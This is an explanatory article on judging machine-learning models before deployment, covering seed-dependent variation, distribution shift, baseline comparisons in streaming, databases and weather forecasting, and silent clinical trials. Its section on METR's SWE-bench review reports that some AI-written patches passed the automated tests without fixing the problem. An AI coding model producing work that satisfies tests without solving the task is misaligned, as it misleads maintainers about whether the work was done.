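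The problem persists when developers start from a larger network. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D’Amour and Heller (2021) report a similar pattern for a network first trained on 300 million images. The researchers changed the seed only for fine-tuning. This is probably the more relevant result for a buyer, because many current products are fine-tuned versions of a large general model.

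On ObjectNet, however, the collection of photographs taken under deliberately varied conditions, the 50 copies differed little in accuracy. They may all have lost accuracy there, but the seed had little effect on the size of any loss.

In the medical experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models with each of two research pipelines, one for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes and one for recognising skin conditions. The retinal models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could have received a good model or a poor one, and the standard test would not have distinguished them.

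The evidence from the skin models is much weaker. The researchers compared the copies on patients with different skin types, graded by tone and reaction to sunlight. In the full paper, sampling noise could explain the variation for skin types II, III and V, although D'Amour and Heller write that the seed caused variation in these subgroups similar to that in the retinal models. If retraining changes the answer for a few borderline patients at random, the gains and losses mostly cancel in a large group but less so in a small one. Scores for small subgroups therefore vary more even when the seed has no particular effect on them.

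Only type IV showed more variation than chance would easily produce (*p* = 0.03). Even with no real effect, four independent tests would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one *p*-value that low. The skin experiment therefore does not settle whether skin type affects how much the choice of seed matters.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues built 100 predictors from BERT, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The seed affected how much a predictor relied on associations between gender and occupation. An employer screening job applications could get a more or less biased tool from the same developer, with the same advertised accuracy.

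The group found similar effects in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Some copies relied more on the patient's physiology, while others relied more on signals of how the hospital operates and would be more likely to fail if its routines changed. In genetics, which model the pipeline produced affected how well risk scores carried over to other populations.

BERT is tiny compared with the language models now on sale, and no hospital could ask a vendor to train one of those ten times from scratch. A vendor could still repeat the fine-tuning, which costs far less. Asking a chatbot the same question twice is a different check. Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same trained network can give several answers. That variation doesn't show how a retrained version would behave.

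### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Although equal held-out scores can conceal such differences, there is good evidence that the scores are still useful for choosing a model. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They went back to the photo site Flickr, took images uploaded in a similar period, gave online workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on them.

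Every model did worse. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well from the old one:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

with both accuracies in percentage points. A model that scored 10 points higher on the old test could be expected to score about 11 points higher on the new one.

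Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first, chance, was too small to explain it, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. The second was that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier scores, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Overuse could still have caused an equal loss for all models, but the result suggests that the large worst-case bias described earlier for reused test sets did not occur here.

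That left a difference between the old and new images. When the researchers kept only the new images that the largest share of workers had chosen as examples of their category, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the old test. When they instead kept images that workers had chosen about as often as those in the old test, matching the rates as closely as possible, it was 11.8 points below. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels. A data-cleaning choice that most readers would skip over can therefore move a test score by about 14 points.

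It's still unclear what made the matched images harder for models. On average, 73% of workers had selected them, against 71% for the original images, so by that measure they should have been no harder. Human accuracy does little to explain the difference either, since in a parallel experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones.

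### Where the straight line holds and where it breaks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in many other cases. They trained more than 3,000 models, varying the model type, its settings, the amount of data and the training length. They then plotted each model's score on held-out data against its score on shifted data. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in shifted scores that a straight line accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

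| Training data | Shifted data | *R*² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same kind of photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
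| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

More data or longer training moved a model up the line but not off it. In several experiments, simple methods such as logistic regression were on the same line as deep networks. Training first on a different, broader collection could put models on another line, as it did for the wildlife cameras, but it didn't for satellite images. A developer who starts from a foundation model can't assume that a line drawn through older models still applies.

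The most important exception for a hospital is Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours and tested them on slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals' slides differed mainly in staining and imaging, and these differences also produce the laboratory signatures found in pathology foundation models.

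Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged its scores, and the models still differed widely, so the seed was only part of the cause. Altering the training images more heavily reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Starting from networks trained on ImageNet did not make the held-out score a better predictor of the score at the new hospital.

A model with a better held-out score sometimes does worse on data from elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the correlation between the two results. Roughly, a model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and the damage may not appear until those features change. A buyer choosing among such models would do worse by picking the top scorer. This matters in medicine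 because medical labels often contain errors, though Sanyal and colleagues prove their result only for linear classifiers.

### How both findings can be true

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the scores might fall on a line. Each image has a difficulty, τ, and each classifier has a single level of skill, *s*. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

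$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

One number, *s*, determines a classifier's accuracy on both test sets, so the first score predicts the second. Suppose the new images are harder, which lowers the value in brackets by 0.5. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 93.3%, and one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%. The order stays the same and the stronger classifier loses less accuracy, as with the real models.

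The two copies in the ink example do equally well on the clinic's photographs but give opposite answers on a melanoma without ink, because they use different features. A single level of skill therefore can't describe them both. The line can hold when the new cases are harder in a general way, but it can break when they change a feature that models with equal scores use differently.

Miller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which the average image of each class moves in a random direction. An image with *d* measurements can move in *d* independent directions, so a random move is very unlikely to line up with the difference between two particular classifiers. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*. The line can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction. Even when nobody picks it, a hospital's new scanner might happen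 to change just the property on which the copies disagree.

The same theory predicts that noise should weaken the linear relationship when its pattern differs from the natural variation in the images. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the small photographs. *R*² was 0.44 when the noise was unrelated from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it varied across pixels as real photographs do.

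The two lines of research also compare different groups of models. The classifiers on the rebuilt ImageNet test had old scores from 21% to 83%, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by 0.1 points. Even with an *R*² of 0.996, a model's shifted score typically differs from the line's prediction by about 6% of the standard deviation of the shifted scores. If that standard deviation were 10 points, the typical difference would be about 0.6 points. That is small compared with the gap between AlexNet and a modern network, but several times the gap between the copies.

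The ranking on the rebuilt test shows this too. The model that had been first, at 82.9%, came third, and the one that had been fourth, at 82.5%, came first. AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

Results on ObjectNet fit both accounts. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which ImageNet models also followed a line on ObjectNet, and the 50 copies hardly differed on it. So a buyer comparing two products can give some weight to a 10-point lead on the same held-out test, particularly if the new setting resembles the old one. A half-point lead is close to a tie, and results on the buyer's own camera or patients are a much better basis for choosing.

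### Asking for several copies

A vendor with the training code can retrain the model several times, run every copy through the same stress tests and report all the results. If one copy in five would fail an important test, three copies give the buyer only a 49% chance of seeing a failure, while ten give an 89% chance. Even ten copies give only a rough estimate of how much the scores vary between copies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

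Comparing retrained copies of a model is useful even before a hospital has correct answers for its new images. If two copies disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, so two copies that disagree on 20% of patients must have an average error rate of at least 10%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the agreement between models to predict their accuracy on shifted data in cases where that accuracy is linearly related to accuracy on the original data. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because copies that all rely on the same shortcut will make the same mistakes.

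The vendor can then ship the copy that does best on a stress test. That works if the copies really differ, but some of the winner's lead will be luck. Suppose ten copies all have a true accuracy of 80% on dark photographs, and the vendor tests each on a different set of 200. The best score will average about 84%. Testing every copy on the same 200 photographs would usually reduce this overestimate, but not eliminate it. The vendor therefore needs to test the chosen copy on a second set of photographs, and the buyer should ask for that score.

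Another option is to average the outputs of all the copies. The result then depends less on any one seed, but several networks have to run for each patient. Averaging also doesn't ensure that the model relies on the right feature. Averaging the copies from seeds A and B gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the output for a melanoma without ink is exactly zero. This doesn't provide a diagnosis, but it is better than a confident wrong answer because a clinic could refer undecided cases to a doctor. If misleading data had led every copy to rely on the ink, the average would be just as wrong as each copy.

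D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers write down stress tests for the intended use, then try to improve the results, for example by altering the training images or building in knowledge of causes. They expect developers to repeat the process because the requirements and the world in which people use the model both change.

### Adding what doctors already know

Developers can also narrow the choice by ruling out behaviour that experts consider wrong. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using data from 85,432 US patients treated for prostate cancer to predict whether each would be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, with cancer stage if everything else stays the same. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both broke this rule and produced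 very different curves from the same data.

The team asked five clinicians which features should always push the prediction in one direction. After discussing the answers with a specialist, they settled on nine, including age, cancer stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein measured in the blood. They then trained two versions of the tree-based model, one unconstrained and one in which a rise in any of the nine features could not raise the predicted chance of survival. Both had an AUROC of 0.77. The unconstrained version's curves rose and fell erratically in places, even where there were many patients, while the constrained version's curves only went down.

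Because the two versions scored equally on the held-out test, the doctors' knowledge could be used to choose between them. Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of between 100 and 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved the scores for sets of 100 and 200 patients and made no difference for larger sets. The two versions' predictions grew more alike with more data, but the difference between them levelled off above zero.

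The experiment mainly used decision trees, so it doesn't directly test deep learning. It also doesn't directly test random seeds, because each sample contained different patients, and some of the variation came from those differences rather than from choices the data didn't determine. Practitioners can apply similar constraints to neural networks, but the study doesn't measure how much that would help.

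Constraints also depend on the experts being right. When the researchers imposed rules that contradicted clinical experience, performance fell, which suggests that testing can reveal some bad rules. But it can't be relied on to reveal a mistaken rule about something the data leave undecided, because the score would not change. Some relationships also change direction, as the one between body temperature and risk did in the mortality models.

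Vallon and colleagues also tested whether doctors could recognise the constrained version from individual predictions. Six clinicians reviewed 216 patients between them. For each patient, they saw one chart per version, showing the five features that had most influenced its prediction, and chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction. The more the versions differed for a patient, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the constrained one (*p* = 0.031). The researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot. Only one clinician saw each patient, so the result gives little indication of how often two doctors would agree.

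The researchers tested both versions on held-out patients from the same national database used for training, so a hospital would still need to validate the constrained version externally.

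## Comparing the model with the method already in use

A model can pass all the earlier checks and still not be worth adopting. Hospitals, video services and weather centres already have ways of making their decisions, and a new model has to outperform those methods by enough to justify the cost of running it. A held-out score can't show this because it measures only the new model.

### What to measure

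Let *C* be the cost of the outcome of one decision, including any harm from mistakes. If an organisation makes *N* decisions a year, and installing, running and retraining the new model costs *K* a year, the average benefit per decision is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[C_{\text{old}}-C_{\text{new}}\big]-\frac{K}{N}$$

where *Q* is the distribution of cases in live use. Benchmarks usually report accuracy on cases from *P*, count every mistake equally and leave out *K*.

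Suppose that over 10,000 decisions the old method makes 1,200 mistakes, each causing 1 unit of harm. The new model makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 995 cause 1 unit of harm and five cause 100 units each. The new model is more accurate, at 90% against the old method's 88%, but its mistakes cause 995 + 500 = 1,495 units of harm against 1,200. It is worse because of five cases in 10,000, and a test set of 1,000 could easily contain none of them.

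The baseline should be the method staff use now, or the simplest method that could replace it, and it should be tuned as carefully as the new model. Developers tend to put more effort into their own model than into the baseline, so an advantage over an untuned baseline may only reflect that extra effort.

Testers can run both methods on the same live cases if neither affects what happens next, as with weather forecasts. A video service's choices do affect what happens next, because a large download now leaves the viewer with less video in reserve. In that case, testers need to assign users to the two methods at random, as in trials with clinicians and patients. They should also record how long each retraining takes, how often the model needs it, and how the old version performs in the meantime.

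A comparison should report average errors and, separately, tail errors, the rare cases where a method does worst. Tail errors take much more data to measure than averages.

### Video streaming with real viewers

A streaming service sends video in chunks of about two seconds and decides how much to compress each one. Less compressed chunks look better but take longer to send, and playback stalls if a chunk arrives late. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) compared ways of making this decision by running a public TV-streaming website called Puffer. They randomly assigned each visit to one of five methods without telling the viewer which. The main experiment covered 637,189 streams over about eight months of 2019, a total of 13.1 years of viewing.

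| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality | Average time on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 32.1 min |
| Planning | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 30.8 min |
| Cautious planning | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 31.0 min |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 31.6 min |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 33.6 min |

The buffer rule, the simple baseline, chooses a chunk size from the amount of video the viewer already has in reserve. The two planning methods estimate the network's speed from the last five chunks and plan several chunks ahead. Pensieve is a neural network that another group had trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method of trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. Fugu is the researchers' own design.

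Only Fugu beat the buffer rule on both stalls and picture quality. In 100 hours of viewing, video would stall for about 11 minutes with the buffer rule and about 8 with Fugu. Pensieve and the planning methods had beaten the buffer rule in earlier tests that replayed recorded network speeds.

Only 4% of streams had any stalls, so measuring them took a lot of viewing. Even with at least 2.5 years of viewing per method, the 95% margin of error on the time stalled was between 13% and 21% of the measured value. The gap between Pensieve's 0.17% and the buffer rule's 0.19% is therefore too small to show a real difference. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of viewing to reliably detect a true difference of 15%. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of roughly that size based on recorded network speeds or live tests lasting hours or days. Viewers with slow connections accounted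 for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls.

Fugu uses a small neural network only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. A conventional planning method then makes the decision. The network learns from chunks that Puffer sent to real viewers, and each prediction can be checked within seconds. When the researchers trained the same neural network on replayed connection speeds instead, it did far worse with real viewers than any other method.

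Pensieve improved after the researchers retrained it on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers, but it still did worse than the buffer rule. A recording of past speeds leaves out much of how a real connection behaves, including how its speed depends on chunk size.

Fugu's network also outputs probabilities for a range of arrival times. Fugu's scoring rule counts one second of stalling as a loss of 100 decibels of picture quality. Suppose a viewer has 3 seconds of video in reserve, and a sharper chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 10% chance of taking 5. The expected stall is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 seconds, a penalty of 20 decibels, which far outweighs a gain of one or two decibels from the sharper picture. Using only the most likely time, 1 second, would predict no stall and miss this penalty. A version of Fugu that worked this way stalled five times as much as the full version.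 The researchers collected just 39 days of viewing for it, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day, which took about six hours on a 48-core server, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well, so the service could have retrained it less often. They suspect that an old version would eventually perform worse.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve, which optimizes for a high data rate, while the other methods optimize directly for the measure of picture quality in the table. The other methods also received the quality of every available chunk in advance. All the video came from one university server, so a company with servers closer to its viewers might get different results.

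### Estimating the size of a database query

Databases can often answer a query in several ways, some of them orders of magnitude slower than others. To choose between them, the software first estimates how many rows match the query, a task called cardinality estimation. Traditional methods store short summaries of each column and often assume that the columns are unrelated. Imagine a table of a million customers, of whom 10% live in France and 2% live in Paris. If the software treats city and country as unrelated, it expects a query for customers in Paris, France, to return 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 rows. The right answer is 20,000. Researchers measure such mistakes with the q-error:

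$$\text{q-error}=\frac{\max(\text{estimate},\,\text{actual})}{\min(\text{estimate},\,\text{actual})}$$

which is 10 in this case.

A model trained on a table can learn how its columns are related, for example that Paris is in France. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2020) compared five learned methods with nine traditional ones on four real tables of between 49,000 and 11.6 million rows. The learned methods were more accurate when the data did not change. But only one, a lightweight design, was about as fast to train and use as the estimators in existing databases, and the others typically took 10 to 1,000 times longer.

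The learned methods did badly when the data changed quickly. While a model is retraining, the database has to answer queries with the old one. If retraining takes time *t* and the data change every *T*, the average error is

$$\bar e=\frac{t}{T}\,e_{\text{stale}}+\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,e_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the q-error is 50 for a stale model and 2 for a fresh one, and retraining takes a minute. If the data change once an hour, the average q-error is 2.8. If they change every two minutes, it is 26, and a traditional method with a steady q-error of 5 would be better. Engineers can shorten the training, but the new model is then less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that some models spent too long out of date and others had too little time to learn from the new data. With less frequent updates, the learned methods could do better than the traditional ones, though no learned method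 was consistently the best.

Most of the learned methods also broke simple logical rules, such as that adding a condition to a query can't increase the number of matching rows. If a model estimates 5,000 customers in Paris and 8,000 customers in Paris over 60, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and an engineer will struggle to work out why a query is slow. Wang and colleagues found the models' mistakes much harder to interpret than those of traditional methods. The study covered queries on a single table, while many real queries combine several.

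Mainstream databases still seem to rely mostly on simpler methods. PostgreSQL estimates row counts from stored summaries such as histograms, according to its documentation (cited in *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox*, 2025). Microsoft's SQL Server has a feature that corrects its estimates using feedback from earlier queries (cited in *SWatcher+*, 2026). *SWatcher+* proposes a way to deploy learned estimators on changing data, so researchers were still working on the update problem almost six years after Wang and colleagues described it. It is less clear what large cloud companies use inside their own services.

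### Weather forecasts and broken records

Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion and energy of the atmosphere on large computers. AI models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Weather centres already use some of them in daily operations, according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). The AI models often beat the physics-based ones on average, but people most need warnings of weather their region has never had before.

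*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The paper defines a record as a later value beyond the most extreme one for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period of the training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

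Across all weather in 2020, all three AI models beat HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES did better than all three at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the intensity of those that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

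Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the two kinds of forecast have different aims. Developers train these AI models to minimise the average squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the mean of all outcomes still possible. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather.

For example, suppose temperatures depart from normal with a standard deviation of 4°C, and a physical forecast equals the true departure plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2°C. Multiplying the physical forecast by 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8, then gives the forecast with the lowest average squared error.

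| Typical error (root mean square) | Physical forecast | Same forecast × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.0°C | 1.8°C |
| Days 12°C above normal | 2.0°C | 2.9°C |

Both forecasts contain the same information, but the scaled one is better on average and worse on the hottest days. It falls short by a fifth of the departure, so its error grows with the size of the extreme, much as Zhang and colleagues observed. This pattern alone therefore doesn't prove that the AI models failed to extrapolate.

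Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and also compared the models on events where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record. In the example above, choosing days this way would favour the scaled forecast, since the physical forecast would be too hot on average. HRES still did better in their test, which suggests that averaging is not the whole explanation. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score designed to measure how much information each forecast contains, and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

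Most weather services base their warnings on probabilities, so a comparison of probability forecasts is closer to what they need. ECMWF makes probability forecasts by running its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Wessel and colleagues compared this ensemble with ensembles from two newer AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, for heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with routine statistical corrections, because few weather services issue the raw output.

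| | ECMWF, raw | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error when predicting whether a record will fall, three days ahead | n/a | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |

The first row uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and gives each system's improvement over the raw ensemble. WeatherNext2's error is 76% of the raw ensemble's and the corrected ensemble's is 86%, so WeatherNext2's error is about 12% lower than the corrected ensemble's. Half of its apparent 24% lead comes from comparing it with the raw ensemble, which few weather services would issue as a forecast.

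The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI systems, but partly because it forecast too many. A service would therefore have little reason to switch to an AI system if it counted only missed records, but a good reason if it also had to deal with false alarms.

Neither study settles the question for every kind of weather. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat in one year, while Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness for cold and wind in models that produce single forecasts. Most AI systems start from a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere, so a weather centre that adopts an AI system can't simply switch the old one off.

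### Software patches that pass the tests

Programmers often judge AI coding systems by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A system writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In the actual projects, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) reads each patch and decides whether to merge it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how well the tests substitute for that review.

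METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

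The study also measured how strict the maintainers were. They reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Before this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below those from the automated tests. After it, the gap was 24 points, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

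The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points. A model with 34% of its patches accepted could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than they show. The uncertainty is still too small to explain the whole gap, which is even larger before the adjustment.

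Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or passed the tests without fixing the problem. The tests rarely failed valid patches. When maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem.

An engineering manager also needs to know how much time the patches save. Suppose a developer takes time *b* to write a fix and time *r* to review an AI patch, and accepts a share *p* of the patches. If a rejected patch is worthless, using the model takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*b* per problem on average, so it saves time only when

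$$r<p\,b$$

With *p* at 50%, using the model saves time only if reviewing its patch takes less than half as long as writing the fix. This threshold is too strict when a rejected patch needs only small corrections, and too lenient when bad patches get through. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The best models could then solve about half of the benchmark's problems.

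METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. For these reasons, METR doesn't claim that the models are unable to write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was about a year old by October 2026, and METR says more recent models might do better. A team choosing a tool now could repeat the study on its own code with a current model, mixing in patches from colleagues to measure how strict its reviewers are.

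### Kidney injury, where the simple models did worse

Simple baselines don't always hold up better than deep networks at a new site. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained five models at Ilsan Hospital in South Korea to predict this sudden loss of kidney function. Three were deep networks, and the two simpler models were a logistic regression and XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees. The team then tested all five on 68,615 admissions at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and 5,623 intensive care admissions in Boston.

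The table gives the AUROC for two versions of each model. The 0-hour version uses data up to the moment of diagnosis, while the 72-hour version predicts the injury from data that end three days earlier.

| | Ilsan, 0 h | Chuncheon, 0 h | Boston, 0 h | Chuncheon, 72 h | Boston, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
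| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| XGBoost | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.630 | 0.779 | 0.620 |

In the internal test at Ilsan, XGBoost scored only slightly below the transformer, and a cautious hospital might have chosen it for its simplicity. In Boston, its score fell to 0.686 while all three deep networks stayed above 0.95, an advantage that the internal test had not shown.

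The deep networks' advantage disappeared at 72 hours in Chuncheon, where both simple models beat all of them. Lee and colleagues write that all the models got substantially worse at the longer horizon, but in Boston the simple models' scores were already low and fell only slightly. XGBoost went from 0.686 to 0.673, while the LSTM dropped from 0.956 to 0.599.

The Boston result calls for caution. At 0 hours, the models' input probably includes much of the creatinine rise that defines the injury, so the task is closer to detection than to prediction. The selection rules could also have created a shortcut. Patients with kidney injury had to have stayed at least 96 hours, while the others needed only 24, and three-quarters of the Boston patients stayed two and a half days or less. A network that reads hourly or time-stamped measurements might identify the injured patients partly by the length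 of their records. Testing the models on patients with equally long records would show whether this happened. Lee and colleagues also did no formal tuning of any model, and tuning the baselines might have improved their results. One of the listed affiliations is a company, AITRICS.

The researchers also simulated live use by running the 0-hour models every 12 hours over the three days before the injury. With an alert threshold of 0.5, staff would have checked 1.5 to 2.4 patients per true case with the transformer, 4.1 to 173 with XGBoost, and 17.6 to 564 with the convolutional network, which had the best AUROC at Ilsan. Some of that difference comes from using the same threshold for every model although their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The convolutional network and the simple models needed much higher thresholds to limit false alarms, and a hospital would set a separate threshold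 for each model before comparing them.

The best choice also depends on how much warning the hospital wants. The transformer is the strongest candidate for detecting an injury as it develops, if it still leads when tested on records of equal length. In Chuncheon, XGBoost had the highest AUROC of the five for predicting an injury three days ahead.

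## Trying the model in the workplace before relying on it

A hospital can run most of the earlier checks on stored data, at its own pace. In live use, nurses take photographs in a hurry, internet connections slow down, and somebody has to act on the model's answer. A model that beats the existing method on past cases can still fail under these conditions, so a careful hospital introduces it in stages and decides beforehand what would make the hospital stop using it.

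### From hidden outputs to a randomized trial

The first stage is the silent trial, in which the people treating the patients can't see the model's output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this stage between developing a model and letting it influence care. In supervised use, staff see the output but a qualified person still checks every case. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the model and compare the results with those of usual practice.

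| | Silent trial | Supervised use | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output | Researchers only | Staff, who still check every case | Staff or patients in one group |
| What it can detect | Missing inputs, changed file formats, unsuitable thresholds, too many alerts | Delays, unusable inputs, unnecessary referrals | Benefit or harm compared with usual practice |
| What it can miss | How people respond to the output | Whether patients are better off than without the model | Rare harms and later changes |
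| Main cost | Connecting the model to live data and waiting for outcomes | Doing the work twice | Many participants and sometimes years of follow-up |
| A reason to stop | Sensitivity below the agreed minimum | Too many patients without a usable result | Outcomes worse than the agreed margin |

A silent trial has to last until enough patients have had the disease, which means about 370 patients to reach the precision described earlier for external validation. If a hospital admits 50 patients a day and 7% of them have sepsis, that takes about three and a half months. If 2% have it, the trial takes about a year.

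Keeping the model's output hidden at first also lets the hospital measure its performance before the alerts can affect care. Once doctors can see the alerts, the results may partly reflect how they respond, which was a concern with Epic's second sepsis model. An alert can also prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event, making a correct alert look false. The hospital should run the exact trained copy it plans to use, since retinal models that differ only in their random seed can perform differently on an unfamiliar camera.

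Researchers don't yet agree on how to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found huge variation in their methods and measures, as mivision reports. A collaboration called Project CANAIRI is developing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until such guidance is in common use, a buyer told that a product has passed a silent trial needs to ask what the researchers measured and what result would have counted as failure.

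### A silent trial that caught a file-format fault

Kwong and colleagues built a deep learning model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases clear up without treatment, while others need surgery to remove an obstruction. Doctors usually monitor these infants with repeated ultrasounds and sometimes invasive tests. The model estimates from an ultrasound image whether a kidney is obstructed, which could spare some infants the invasive tests.

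The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images. The team then ran it silently on 523 kidneys at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto from August to December 2020.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after correcting the file format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

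In the first silent trial, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that were not. The team first suspected a change in the patient population. The new infants were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

Most of the drop came from the file format. The training images were JPEGs, a compressed format, and the new ones were PNGs. Applying the same cropping and brightness adjustments to both didn't help. When the team also saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. A hospital that validated the model only on old JPEGs would have missed the problem.

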